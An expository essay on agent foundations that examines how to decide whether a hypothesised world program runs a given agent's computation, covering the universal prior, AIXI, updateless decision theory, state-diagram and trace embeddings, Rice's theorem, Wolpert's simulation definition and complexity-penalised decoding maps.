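# How to tell whether a hypothesis about the world runs a given agent's computation

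## World programs and the problem of finding the agent in them

Agent foundations is a field between theoretical computer science and philosophy that studies idealised reasoners and decision-makers. Much of its work concerns agents that, like all physical agents, are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent can represent a hypothesis about the world as a computer program whose run contains everything that happens, including the agent's own thinking. To use the hypothesis, the agent must first know whether its own computation takes place in that run, and where, but an arbitrary program has no label showing this.

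An *agent program* is the source code whose output, on a given input, is the agent's decision. A *world program* takes no input, and its run is a hypothesis about the whole world. A *location criterion* is a rule that takes an agent program and a world program and determines whether, and where, the world program runs the agent program. Decision theory needs such a rule because an agent that compares actions by their consequences must know which events vary with its choice. The agent's beliefs also depend on such a rule, since a world program that never runs the agent cannot be the agent's world.

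### The universal prior

Infinitely many world programs fit any finite body of experience, so the agent needs a way to weight them. The usual choice is the *universal prior*, a distribution over programs that goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s formalised the old advice to prefer simple explanations. It is defined using a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run every program. A program of length ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. Soares (2015) explains in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that the discount is this steep because the number of possible explanations grows exponentially with their length, so any particular long one can have only a small share of the total weight.

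A toy machine with only four programs is enough to show the arithmetic.

| Program | Weight | What it prints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 000000… |
| 10 | 1/4 | 010101… |
| 110 | 1/8 | 001100… |
| 111 | 1/8 | 111111… |

No program in the list is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights from exceeding 1 (here it is exactly 1). Suppose an observer sees a first bit of 0. This rules out program 111. The remaining programs, 0, 10 and 110, have a combined weight of 7/8, so their probabilities become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Only program 10 prints a 1 as its second bit, so the observer should expect a 1 there with probability 2/7. If the second bit is 0, programs 0 and 110 remain, with probabilities 4/5 and 1/5, and the probability that the third bit is a 1 is 1/5.

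Solomonoff induction is this procedure applied to all programs at once. Solomonoff showed in 1978 that its predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable distribution generates the bits. Solomonoff induction is not computable, because no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print its next bit.

The weights also depend on the machine. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, objected that there are infinitely many universal Turing machines, hence infinitely many universal priors, and that nobody knows what a justification for picking one would look like. In the toy case, a machine that swaps the codewords 0 and 111 gives the endless string of 1s a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/8. For universal machines, the disagreement is limited. If machine A can run machine B's programs using a 100-bit interpreter, then every program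 for B has a counterpart for A that is 100 bits longer, so A's weight for any string is at most 2^100 times smaller than B's. This factor is fixed but large, and any location criterion that measures complexity in bits depends on the same arbitrary choice of machine.

### Agents with fixed channels

In Solomonoff induction, the n-th bit that a program prints is by definition the n-th observation. The predictor reads the bits from outside the program, so there is never a need to find the predictor inside it.

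AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000, adds a channel from the agent to the environment. In the deterministic version that Soares presents, an environment is a program that takes the list of actions so far and computes the next observation, which includes a numerical reward. AIXI starts from the universal prior over such environments and discards those that contradict its history. It then computes the expected reward of every possible sequence of h actions, where h is a fixed horizon, and performs the first action of the best sequence. Soares grants that this almost completely solves the problem Hutter posed. The format of the hypothesis again fixes the agent's place in it. Actions enter at the environment's input and observations leave at its output. AIXI has no beliefs about where it is because the set-up doesn't allow for any.

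A program for a physical universe does not have this format, since it takes no input. Dai described a consequence of this in an online discussion of AIXI. If a short program P computes the universe, the simplest environment that fits AIXI's history is presumably P plus some extra code. The extra code overwrites the physics at the agent's output port with actions that arrive from outside, and copies out whatever happens at the input port. On this hypothesis, the agent's thinking happens outside the universe. AIXI would therefore expect its actions to keep arriving after an accident had destroyed its processor, as long as the ports survived.

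Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call agents of this type "dualistic". An embedded agent, by contrast, is smaller than its environment, is made of the same kind of parts, and has no well-defined input and output channels. One reason it lacks such channels is that an environment much larger than the agent may contain other copies of it. If two robots have the same source code and the same experiences, they make the same decisions. The agent's output then has no single point of entry into the world, and whether the agent controls one robot or both depends on where we draw the boundary around it.

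Even a single agent can affect the world in ways other than through its output, as Soares shows with the Heating Up game. An agent faces a box with ten prizes. It can take one prize, for a reward of 1, or crack the box and take all ten, for a reward of 10. Cracking the box means reversing a hash (finding an input that a scrambling function turns into a given value), which takes a great deal of computation. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat, so the reward depends on how the agent arrived at its action as well as on the action itself. Two agents could send the same command down the output channel, one after a little computation and the other after a lot, and only the first would get its prize. An environment of AIXI's kind receives only the command, so it cannot treat the two agents differently.

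An agent with realistic computing limits is still missing from its own hypotheses. Soares considers an inductor that examines only programs below a certain length that run for at most t steps per turn. To examine them all, the inductor itself must run for more than t steps per turn, and so must any world that contains it. Its hypotheses therefore exclude the world it is in, and it assigns probability zero to its own existence.

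### The world as a program that calls the agent

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, dropped the channels. He wrote the agent's source code as S, its input (all its memories and sensory data, as one bit string) as X, and its possible outputs as Y, Z and so on. The agent must work out what follows if S returns Y instead of Z on input X. Dai started with abstract computations. Any program that calls S as a subroutine with input X will then receive Y, and someone who knows the program can trace how this changes the rest of its run. He treated the physical universe as another program that runs S, or, more generally, as a mathematical object with S embedded in it.

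The agent has a list of world programs P1, P2, … that it cares about and a utility function U over their execution histories E1, E2, …. For each candidate output it forms a probability distribution over the joint histories, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, put this into a formula:

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E), summed over all sequences E = ⟨E1, E2, …⟩.

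Here M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs will run as E describes if the agent returns Y on input X. For fixed X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1 over all E. Dai notes that U breaks up into a utility function and a weight for each program when the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another. The universal prior is a natural source for the weights.

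The approach came to be called updateless decision theory (UDT), and Dai's first example shows why. In the problem known as counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for 100 dollars. On tails it pays the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Dai wrote the situation as a short Python program, which amounts to the following:

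```
1   world(coin):
2       balance ← 100
3       if coin is heads and S(heads) is "pay":
4           balance ← balance − 100
5       if coin is tails and Predict(S, heads) is "pay":
6           balance ← balance + 10,000
```

Line 1 makes the coin a parameter, so the listing represents two world programs, one for each side of the coin. The agent gives each a weight of one half. Line 2 gives the agent 100 dollars to start with. In line 3 the heads world calls the agent program with the input "heads", and line 4 subtracts the payment if the call returns "pay". In line 5 the tails world passes the agent's source code and the input the agent would have received on heads to Omega's prediction procedure, instead of calling the agent program. Line 6 adds the prize if the prediction is "pay".

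When the agent receives the input "heads", its balance in the heads world is 0 dollars if it pays and 100 if it refuses. Dai's agent still includes the tails world when it calculates expected value, whereas an agent that updated on its input would give that world probability zero and refuse. If Predict returns "pay" with probability p when S pays and probability q when S refuses, paying has an expected value of 50 + 5,000p dollars and refusing 100 + 5,000q. Paying is therefore better when p exceeds q by more than one percentage point. With a perfect predictor (p = 1, q = 0), paying averages 5,050 dollars and refusing 100.

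The answer depends on the difference between p and q, which is a claim about how S affects line 5. To assess that claim, the agent has to look inside the prediction procedure, whose body Dai does not show. If the procedure runs S on the input "heads", then the tails world calls S as the heads world does, but one level further down. Effects that reach a program because it calls S are the *computational consequences* of the agent's output. But Omega might instead have its own version of the agent, S′, perhaps rewritten to run faster, which shares no line of code with S and always gives the same output. The tails world then never calls S, but the choice of an output for S still determines what S′ returns. Dai calls this wider class of effects *logical consequences*. They can occur without full equivalence, as with a subroutine that returns only the first bit of S's output, or one that agrees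 with S on only some inputs.

The two notions differ in how hard they are for the agent to apply. In a given programming language, the agent can find calls to S by searching the text, but no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same output. An embedded agent needs the logical consequences, because a world program made up of physical laws and an initial state has no subroutine labeled as the agent. The agent in such a program is a pattern of particles or field values that computes what S computes. The agent is easy to find in Dai's listing because he was designing the problem and could write S into line 3.

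Locating the agent also replaces some of the Bayesian updating used in other theories. In Dai's second example, an urn holds five red and five white balls. The world program draws them one by one and calls S before each draw, with the list of colours so far as input. S returns a probability that the next ball is red, and the program scores it logarithmically. A parameter n encodes the order of the draws, so there is one world program for each of the 10! = 3,628,800 orders. Suppose S receives the input "one red ball so far". It can ignore every order that begins with white, because those programs never call it with this input and so its answer doesn't affect them. Of the remaining orders, four ninths continue with a red ball, so the answer with the best average score is 4/9. This is also the Bayesian answer, and Dai's sample run shows it, but S reaches it by finding where the world programs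 call it with this input, without setting any probability to zero and renormalising.

A mistake about where the agent is located would therefore damage its predictions as well as its choices. The longer the list of programs, the more places the agent has to look for itself. Dai recommends that, by default, an agent in a general decision theory have preferences over all mathematical structures, an idea he takes from the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every such structure exists physically. The agent would then have to find itself everywhere in mathematics where its decisions make a difference.

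### What the mathematical intuition leaves open

In Dai's description, the agent looks into a world program, finds every place where the program calls S with input X, and chooses its output accordingly. It searches using a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which supplies beliefs about the likely consequences of each output. Dai introduced this subroutine as a placeholder and called the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem. In McAllister's restatement, the subroutine is a function M, whose values must only be nonnegative and add up to 1. The formalism doesn't even specify how much access M has to the world programs' source code.

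These conditions are too weak to determine where the agent is. An M that gives the histories the same probabilities regardless of Y satisfies the definition, but an agent that uses it does not find itself in any program and is indifferent between all its outputs. An M under which the weather on a distant planet varies with Y also satisfies the definition. Any given M implies a location criterion, namely that the agent is present in the programs whose predicted histories change with its output, but the theory has no rule for which M is right.

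Dai later revised the theory to create UDT1.1, in which the agent chooses the mapping from inputs to outputs with the highest expected utility before it considers its actual input. It then returns the output that the mapping gives for that input. UDT1.1 still relies on a mathematical intuition that the theory does not specify.

Soares found the same gap while studying prediction. He wanted a counterpart of Solomonoff's problem for agents inside the world, with a score for how well an algorithm learns about the environment that computes it. The obvious choice is to score the algorithm only against Turing machines that embed it, because almost no computable environments contain it. He therefore asked, "What does it mean for a Turing machine to 'embed' an algorithm?" He had no answer, and remarked that intuitions about embedding had proved hard to formalise.

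In 2014, Dai discussed whether UDT already contains the answer with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares also worked. Dai thought the difficulty was an instance of the more general problem of applying mathematical facts to physical systems. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no physical computer will ever find a counterexample to it, but to apply the theorem to a particular computer, one must judge whether that computer is searching for counterexamples. Judging whether a physical system embodies a given decision algorithm is the same kind of task. Dai argued that any generally intelligent reasoner must be able to make such judgments, so agents need no special rules to connect them with physics. Yudkowsky accepted that UDT might supply part of the answer, but objected that it does not specify exactly how to identify the processes in a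 universe that are computationally isomorphic to oneself (that have the same structure as one's own computation). He agreed that a good mathematical intuition ought to recognise them, but nobody has one available, so he thought Dai's approach only reduced one unsolved problem to another.

Dai's analogy holds for recognising a computation in a piece of matter, but it is weaker when applied to decision theory. In the analogy, the reasoner applies a known truth, Fermat's Last Theorem, to a machine. An agent that has not yet decided must work out what would follow for the world if S returned "pay" and what would follow if S returned "refuse". S is a fixed program, so one of these suppositions is mathematically false, and being able to recognise computations does not by itself tell the agent what follows from a false statement about one of them. Later proposals gave definite procedures for working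 this out, including a search for proofs about what the world program does if the agent acts in a certain way.

### Three tests for a location criterion

We can ask three questions about every such proposal. The first is whether the criterion is well defined, meaning that the world program and the agent program together determine the verdict without anyone's judgment. The unspecified mathematical intuition doesn't meet this standard, but "the world program contains a subroutine that always gives the same output as S" does, at least once someone has chosen a programming language and defined "subroutine".

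The second question is whether the criterion can be computed, since even a well-defined criterion may be one that no algorithm can apply. Equivalence with S is uncomputable in general. This is a less serious problem than vagueness, because the universal prior is also uncomputable and theorists still use it as an ideal. But an agent that runs on a real machine needs at least an approximation, so it helps to know whether one exists.

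The third question is whether the criterion resists *spurious matches*, cases in which it reports the agent although nothing in the world runs the agent's computation. Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* gives an extreme example. If the rules that connect physical states with an agent's experiences can be arbitrarily complicated, one can defend the hypothesis that the universe is a single apricot, each of whose atoms has its own link to some complex experience. Some criteria penalize long rules for this reason. Spurious matches can cost the agent money in counterfactual mugging. Suppose that Omega's procedure ignores S and always predicts a refusal, but the agent's criterion wrongly finds S in it. The agent pays on heads, expecting to average 5,050 dollars, but averages only 50, half of what it would have had by refusing.

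The opposite error is a *missed match*, in which the criterion misses an agent that is there. A criterion that is too strict can easily make this error. If the agent counts only literal calls to S, and Omega predicts it perfectly by running the rewritten version S′, the agent will treat line 5 as independent of its choice and keep its 100 dollars on heads. Omega foresees this and pays nothing on tails.

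## Finding the agent's machine states inside the world program's run

The most direct way to find an agent in a world program is to look for the agent's machinery there. If the agent and world programs are both Turing machines, they are the same kind of object, so "the world runs the agent" can be defined as a precise relation between them. A Turing machine has a finite, fixed set of rules, which it applies step by step during a run. A criterion can therefore look for the agent's rules among the world's rules, or for the agent's *trace* (the sequence of configurations it passes through in a run) in the world's trace. These two criteria fail in different ways, because a world may contain the agent's rules without ever applying them, or produce the agent's trace using different rules.

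### Matching the state diagrams

A Turing machine has a finite set of states and a head that sits on one cell of an endless tape. Here the tape holds only 0s and 1s. In each step the machine reads the cell under its head, writes a symbol there, moves the head one cell left or right or leaves it in place, and enters a new state. We can draw the rules as a diagram with a node for each state and an arrow for each rule. Each arrow's label gives the symbol read, the symbol written and the move. Every state has two outgoing arrows, one for each symbol the machine might read, except the final states, which have none because the machine halts there.

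The example here is a very small agent program, A, which copies the first cell into the cell on its right, goes back to the first cell and halts.

| State | On reading 0 | On reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| start | write 0, move right, enter carry-0 | write 1, move right, enter carry-1 |
| carry-0 | write 0, move left, enter done | write 0, move left, enter done |
| carry-1 | write 1, move left, enter done | write 1, move left, enter done |
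| done | (halts) | (halts) |

Let M be the world program, also written as a Turing machine. A *simulation embedding* of A in M is a relation R that pairs states of A with states of M and meets two conditions:

1. R pairs every initial state of A with some state of M.
2. If R pairs p with q, and an arrow labelled α leads from p to p′, then an arrow labelled α also leads from q to some state q′, and R pairs p′ with q′.

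The definition adapts a tool from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software. Condition 2 requires the counterpart of "start" in M to have the same two labels as "start" and arrows that lead to counterparts of "carry-0" and "carry-1". The same requirement applies to each later state until A halts, so M contains a replica of A's diagram. The replica can begin anywhere in M, and the counterpart of "done" can have any arrows, because "done" has none. M can therefore do other things before and after it runs A, in effect calling A as a subroutine, as the heads world calls S in Dai's listing.

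But an embedding of a physical agent should be *dynamic*, meaning that the world can stop the agent for good, for instance by dropping an anvil on it. It should also be *concurrent*, meaning that the rest of the world keeps going while the agent computes, and *interruptible*, meaning that the world can cut the agent off in the middle of a computation. A simulation embedding is dynamic, because M may enter the replica once, a thousand times or endlessly. It is neither concurrent nor interruptible, because M runs the replica like a subroutine and does nothing else until A halts.

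A *weak simulation embedding* loosens condition 2. If R pairs p with q, and an arrow labelled α leads from p to p′, then an arrow labelled α must still lead from q to some q′. A path of arrows must then lead from q′ to some state q″ that R pairs with p′, but R need not pair p′ with q′ itself. (The path may have length zero, so every simulation embedding is also a weak one.) M can use the steps along the path to run the rest of the world. The definition requires only that the path exists, so M may leave it, in which case the world has interrupted the agent.

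Both definitions still depend on how the agent is written. If A makes the same copy in a different way, its diagram changes and the embedding may disappear. An *embedding up to equivalence* is therefore a pair (A′, R), where A′ is any machine that computes the same function as A, and R is a weak simulation embedding of A′ in M. This version is *semantic*, meaning that it depends on what the agent computes. It is meant for cases like Omega's rewritten version S′.

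| Requirement | Simulation | Weak simulation | Up to equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | yes | yes | yes |
| Concurrent | no | yes | yes |
| Interruptible | no | yes | yes |
| Decidable | yes, quickly | yes, quickly | no |
| Semantic | no | no | yes |

An algorithm can decide the first two by elimination. It starts with every pair of a state of A and a state of M, deletes each pair that breaks condition 2, and repeats this until no more pairs can be deleted. If every initial state of A is still paired with a state of M, the remaining pairs form an embedding. Otherwise, no embedding exists. The number of pairs is the number of states of A times the number of states of M, so the running time grows polynomially with the number of states. For the weak version, the algorithm first computes which states of M can reach which others.

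### States the world never enters

A machine's state diagram shows everything the machine could do, including things it never does. For example, suppose a world machine has a single working state and writes 0 and moves right forever. If we add A's four states to its diagram, with no arrow leading to them from the working state, the new machine has exactly the same run as the old one, an endless row of 0s. But the new machine now has a simulation embedding of A, which is a spurious match. An agent that discarded every world program that didn't contain it would discard the original machine and keep the new one.

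We could fix this by requiring that M's run actually enters the counterpart of "start", but the criterion would then be undecidable. For any program H, we can build a world machine that runs H and enters the replica of A if and only if H halts. An algorithm that could always tell whether a run reaches the replica would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If M does enter the replica, we can confirm it by running M long enough, but in general we can't establish that M never will.

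Even this repair is not enough for the weak version. When a machine reads a 0, it can write either of two symbols and make any of three moves, so the arrow for reading a 0 has six possible labels. The arrow for reading a 1 also has six, so a state's two arrows can be labelled in only 36 ways. We can build a world machine with 36 states, one for each combination, and arrange them in a ring so that both arrows from each state lead to the next.

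Every agent program that uses this alphabet, however large, has a weak simulation embedding in the ring. To build one, we pair each of the agent's non-final states with the ring state that has the same two labels, and pair its final states with any ring states. Whichever arrow the agent follows, the ring has one with the same label, and from there a path leads to the counterpart of the agent's next state. The ring enters all its states repeatedly, so none of them is unused. But the ring can't even copy a cell, because after the counterpart of "start" it passes through the counterparts of both "carry-0" and "carry-1", whichever symbol it has read.

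The weak condition doesn't restrict what M does to the tape between two of the agent's steps, so M may move the head away from the agent's data or overwrite it. Requiring M to leave the agent's tape and head position as they were would defeat one reason for allowing extra steps, which was to let M keep the agent's memory in scattered cells and move between them. A rule that protects scattered memory has to specify which cells of the world stand for which cells of the agent, and the state diagrams don't contain that information.

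### A universal machine on which the agent runs

The opposite error occurs when the agent's program is in the world's data. A universal Turing machine U runs other machines from descriptions on its tape. Suppose U has 20 states and the agent has a thousand. When U runs the agent from the tape, the agent's computation takes place, but the simulation embedding normally misses it because U's diagram contains no replica of the agent's. Two of the agent's states can share a counterpart in U only if they have the same labels, and so do the states they lead to, for as long as neither halts. A thousand states could share 20 counterparts only if the agent's program were extremely repetitive.

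Changing to weak embeddings doesn't fix the underlying fault, because U still has the same diagram whatever is on its tape. If a given agent is embedded in U, the criterion detects it even when U is running a weather forecast. If the agent isn't embedded, the criterion misses it even when U is running only that agent.

This case is the normal one for an agent that uses the universal prior. The prior weights programs for one fixed universal machine U, so all the hypotheses are different tapes for the same diagram. To tell them apart, we would have to translate each program into its own Turing machine. Among many ways to do this, we could compile the program into specialised states, or build a machine that writes the program on the tape and then behaves like U. These two translations have the same output, but the diagram criterion can give them different verdicts. The criterion is well defined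 for a pair of Turing machines, so we can apply it to a world program only after we have chosen a translation.

### Rice's theorem and equivalent programs

Embedding up to equivalence fails the test of computability because of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in the 1950s. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, states it for partial computable functions, the functions that programs compute, including programs that never halt on some inputs. The theorem says that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all partial computable functions have that property or none do.

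The proof uses such an algorithm to solve the halting problem. We assume that the function that is undefined on every input lies outside G (if it lies inside, the same argument works with the functions outside G instead). Let F be a program whose function is in G. To find out whether a program H halts, we write a program K that takes an input y, runs H, discards the result and then runs F on y. If H halts, K computes the same function as F, which is in G. If H runs forever, K never outputs anything, so its function is outside G. Applying the algorithm to K would therefore tell us whether H halts.

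For a fixed world machine M, whether an agent is embedded in M up to equivalence depends, by definition, only on the function the agent computes. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this correctly for every agent unless the answer is the same for all of them. The answer is the same for all agents when M is the ring of 36 states, so the question is decidable in that case, but the test is worthless because it can't distinguish between agents.

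Considering only agents that always halt doesn't help. Suppose a world machine M never changes a cell. Every machine embedded in M leaves its tape as it was, so a halting agent is embedded up to equivalence exactly if it always returns its input unchanged. Now suppose an agent, given an input of n bits, runs a machine H for n steps. If H has halted by then, the agent flips a bit of the input; otherwise it returns the input unchanged. This agent always halts, and it is embedded in M up to equivalence exactly if H never halts.

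For agents whose inputs have a fixed maximum length, the obstacle is the amount of computation required. If two programs always halt and their inputs have at most n bits, we can compare them by running both on all 2^(n+1) − 1 inputs. For 20 bits, that is about two million runs of each program. Dai's agent takes its whole memory as input, and even if that memory were only a few hundred bits, no physical computer could finish the comparison. We would also have to find a suitable A′ first.

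### Matching the traces

The second structural criterion ignores what the world machine could do and looks only at what it does. Write the world's trace as w₀, w₁, w₂, …, where each w is a complete configuration: the state, the contents of the tape and the position of the head. Write the agent's trace on a given input as a₀, a₁, …, aₙ. A *decoding map* D translates configurations of the world into configurations of the agent. The world's trace matches the agent's if there are increasing times t₀ < t₁ < … < tₙ such that

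D(w_{tᵢ}) = aᵢ for every i from 0 to n.

The times need not be consecutive, so the world can do other things between the agent's steps. States that the world never enters don't matter. The universal machine U is no longer a problem either, because it records the agent's state, tape and head position on its own tape and updates the record after each simulated step. A map that reads this record at the right moments finds the agent's whole trace. Given a particular D, we can search for a match by running the world and checking for the agent's configurations in order. If the trace is there, the search will find it, but if it isn't, the search may go on forever.

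A trace match can still miss a faster version of the agent, S′. If S′ skips half of S's intermediate steps, a map that only translates notation won't find S's trace in a world that runs S′. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether an agent is identified by its code or by its behaviour, and the definition of a trace match doesn't settle that.

The answer depends on which maps we allow as D. Suppose we allow all of them, and the world program only counts, so its configurations are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The following table shows two decoding maps for the same three moments.

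| World | Map D | Map E |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | start, head on cell 1, tape 10 | start, head on cell 1, tape 00 |
| 6 | carry-1, head on cell 2, tape 10 | carry-0, head on cell 2, tape 00 |
| 7 | done, head on cell 1, tape 11 | done, head on cell 1, tape 00 |

The maps D and E both satisfy the definition, but the counter copies a 1 between moments 5 and 7 under D and a 0 under E.

The construction works in general. If the agent's trace has n + 1 configurations, we can pick any n + 1 moments at which the world's configurations all differ. D is then a lookup table that sends the first of those configurations to a₀, the second to a₁ and so on, with arbitrary values everywhere else. Since the configurations all differ, D is a function, and the traces match. A world that passes through a million different configurations therefore contains the trace of every agent program that halts within 999,999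 steps.

Repeating runs offer only limited protection. If a deterministic machine returns to an earlier configuration, it repeats the same loop forever. A loop of k different configurations can't match a trace with more than k different ones, but it matches every trace with k or fewer, because a configuration that appears too early in one round appears again in the next. A world that cycles through three configurations is therefore enough to match the copying machine.

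With unrestricted maps, the trace criterion is well defined and often easy to apply, because one only has to check that the world's run is varied enough. But it does not rule out spurious matches. As a filter on the universal prior, it removes only worlds that are too short or too repetitive. A match also doesn't show the agent how the world depends on its choice. In counterfactual mugging, a stretch of the world's run matches S returning "pay" under one table and S returning "refuse" under another.

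Requiring D to be computable doesn't help, because a program can store any finite table. The table is suspicious because it contains all of the agent's computation. Whoever writes it must first run A to fill in the right-hand column, and the counter only supplies different labels. One response is to limit the map's length or penalize longer maps. Another is to require that the map also work in cases that didn't happen.

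### Maps that cover every starting point

If the first cell had held a 0, a real copying machine would have copied a 0, but the counter would still have gone from 5 to 7. We might therefore start the world from many different configurations and require one map to give the right trace in every case. A world program has only a single run, but we can change its initial configuration and see what follows.

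An example of Wolpert's meets this demand and is still trivial. He wanted to show that a universe with Newtonian physics can contain a universal computer without anyone having to measure or set positions with infinite precision. He considered point masses moving through a vacuum under their mutual gravity. From the possible combinations of their positions and momenta, he selected an infinite grid of starting points whose trajectories never cross, and labelled each with a different initial configuration of a universal Turing machine. After each unit of time, the point that the masses have reached gets the label of the machine's next configuration. No point gets two labels, because the trajectories never cross. Several points may share a label, since a Turing machine can reach the same configuration from different initial ones. When the machine halts, all later points on that trajectory keep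 the label of the halting configuration.

This labelling does not depend on gravity, even though under it the masses count as carrying out every computation and respond correctly to every change of program or data. A single particle drifting through empty space at constant speed would work equally well if we gave it a different momentum for each initial configuration. Covering every starting point makes the map larger, but we still have to run the universal machine to find each next label, as with the table for the counter, so the masses do none of the computing.

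Wolpert's general definition of simulation deals with this by fixing how to read the result. He divides a universe V into a computer N and its surroundings W, and writes g(t, w, n) for the state of V at time t if the surroundings start in state w and the computer in state n. V simulates another universe V′, with evolution function g′, if three functions exist. For each starting state (w′, n′) of V′ and each duration Δt′, they supply a time τ, a starting state ω for the surroundings and a starting state η for the computer, such that

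g(t, ω, η)_N = ⟨g′(Δt′, w′, n′)⟩ for all t ≥ τ.

The left side is the computer's state at time t. The right side is the state of V′ after Δt′, written as a bit string in a standard code. So from time τ onward the computer has to display the correct answer in a notation fixed in advance, and a lookup table can no longer supply that answer afterwards.

However, the table can supply it beforehand. Wolpert normally requires only that the three functions be computable. In a universe where nothing ever changes, the function that prepares the computer can therefore compute the future state of V′ and write it on the computer's tape at the start. The tape then displays the right answer at every later time, so by the definition the frozen universe simulates every universe whose evolution is computable. Wolpert also describes a stricter arrangement, in which the computer starts with only the program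 and its surroundings hold only the data. A frozen universe can't simulate anything under this arrangement, because its computer would go on displaying the program.

Wolpert's definition concerns what a universe can simulate from a suitable starting state, whereas an agent wants to know what a particular world simulates from its actual starting state. He uses Rice's theorem to show that even the broader question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every pair of universes whether one can simulate the other.

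Wolpert also proves that a universe can simulate itself if its evolution is computable and it contains a universal computer of the stricter type. For any future moment, there is a program that makes the computer eventually output the state of the whole universe at that moment, including the computer's own state. In general, the output must come later than the moment it describes. The simulated universe contains a computer that runs the same simulation, and so on. He thinks it makes no sense to ask which of the resulting instances of a person is the real one. A criterion for locating an agent in such a world would have to return a series of places, as Dai's theory allows.

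### Fixing the agent's place in advance

A theorist can also avoid the search by stipulating where the agent is. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) does this in defining the best possible agent for an environment that contains it. In the first of the definition's two stages, *space embedding*, the environment stores the agent's code and memory and can read and overwrite them, but a separate, unlimited device still runs the code. At each step the agent proposes a next version of itself, and the environment returns the version that will run.

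Space embedding is enough to rule out an agent that does well in every environment, because for each agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Such an environment has to recognise the agent, which is easy when it can read the agent's code. But if it compares the code symbol by symbol, the agent could get the reward by adding one instruction that does nothing.

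In the second stage, *space-time embedding*, the separate device disappears and the environment computes the agent. Let π₁ be the bits that the designers write into the agent's place at the start, and π₂, π₃, … what the environment makes of that place later. The value of a history is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)],

with the sum taken over all possible πₜ. Here ρ is the probability of the next contents, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and the weights γₜ add up to 1 over time. The best agent is the π₁ with the highest value among all strings of at most l bits. Without a limit on the length, the best π₁ might be infinitely long. The formula contains no actions or observations, because whatever passes between the agent and the rest of the world is just part of the environment's computation.

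Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed local rule. The agent begins as a square of l cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, called its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good initial square develops ways to avoid them.

This criterion identifies the agent as whatever starts in that square. It is well defined, and applying it at the first step takes no computation, but it becomes less informative over time. Orseau and Ring point out that the boundary between agent and environment may soon blur or vanish, that the heart may drift away from its original cells, and that at later times πₜ is only the part of the environment that the utility function evaluates, which could even be the whole environment. They leave open what part of the overall computation makes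 the agent who it is.

Soares objected that the definition needs a distribution ρ that already expresses our beliefs about the environment, so it offers little guidance on how an embedded agent should form those beliefs. The address has a similar limitation. The designers know it because they put the agent there, and Orseau and Ring say that only the processes that define π₁ exercise genuine choice. An agent that starts with a universal prior over world programs has no such address for any of them. If Omega runs a copy of the agent elsewhere in the grid, that copy is outside the square, even though its output decides whether Omega pays.

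## Charging for the complexity of the map that reads the agent out of the world

An agent that considers many world programs needs an address in each of them, and no designer can supply all these addresses in advance. It also needs protection against decoding maps that contain its whole run, such as the lookup table that finds any agent in a counter. One proposal for both problems is to charge for the map. We write the decoding map D as a program that takes the run of the world program W and outputs the agent's trace, and treat the pair (W, D) as a single hypothesis. Its weight is

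2^(−(ℓ(W) + ℓ(D))),

where ℓ is the length in bits. An extra bit in the map then costs as much as an extra bit in the laws of physics. If no map is the beginning of another, the weights of all the pairs that share a world W add up to at most 2^(−ℓ(W)). This holds even if W is infinite and contains infinitely many copies of the agent.

The numbers in this example are invented. A deterministic world program has 1,000 bits. The agent's program S has 20,000 bits, its input X has 80,000, and it needs a million steps to reach a decision. Somewhere in this world, a computer runs S on X. A map to the computer needs a 500-bit address and a 1,500-bit rule for translating voltages into symbols, or 2,000 bits in total. Far away, a cloud of dust happens to form the same computer, with the 100,000 bits of S and X in its memory. A given pattern of that length occurs by chance about once in 2^100,000 places,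 so an address that singles out the cloud takes about 100,000 bits. A lookup table needs neither the computer nor the cloud, but at 10 bits for each of the agent's steps, it takes 10 million bits.

| Map leads to | Length of map | Length of pair |
|---|---|---|
| the computer | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| the cloud of dust | 101,500 | 102,500 |
| a lookup table | 10,000,000 | 10,001,000 |

The pair for the computer outweighs the pair for the cloud by a factor of 2^99,500. More clouds would make little difference, because even 2^300 of them would together weigh only as much as one cloud with an address 300 bits shorter.

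### UDASSA

The idea goes back to a mailing list on which Dai and others discussed theories in which every possible world exists. Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, listed four ways to distribute probability over "observer-instants", single moments in the life of an observer. Two of them use the universal prior of the string that encodes the observer-instant, or an equivalent weight on the inputs that produce it. The other two describe an observer-instant as a world w plus an index j. If j carries no penalty, every observer-instant in w gets the full weight of w. Dai rejected this because very short programs that only count, and so pass through every string, would dominate. Dividing the weight of w by the number N of observer-instants in it gives the index a penalty of log₂ N bits. This works only if N is finite and someone has decided what counts as an observer. Dai noted that the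 string-based measures are less sensitive to that decision.

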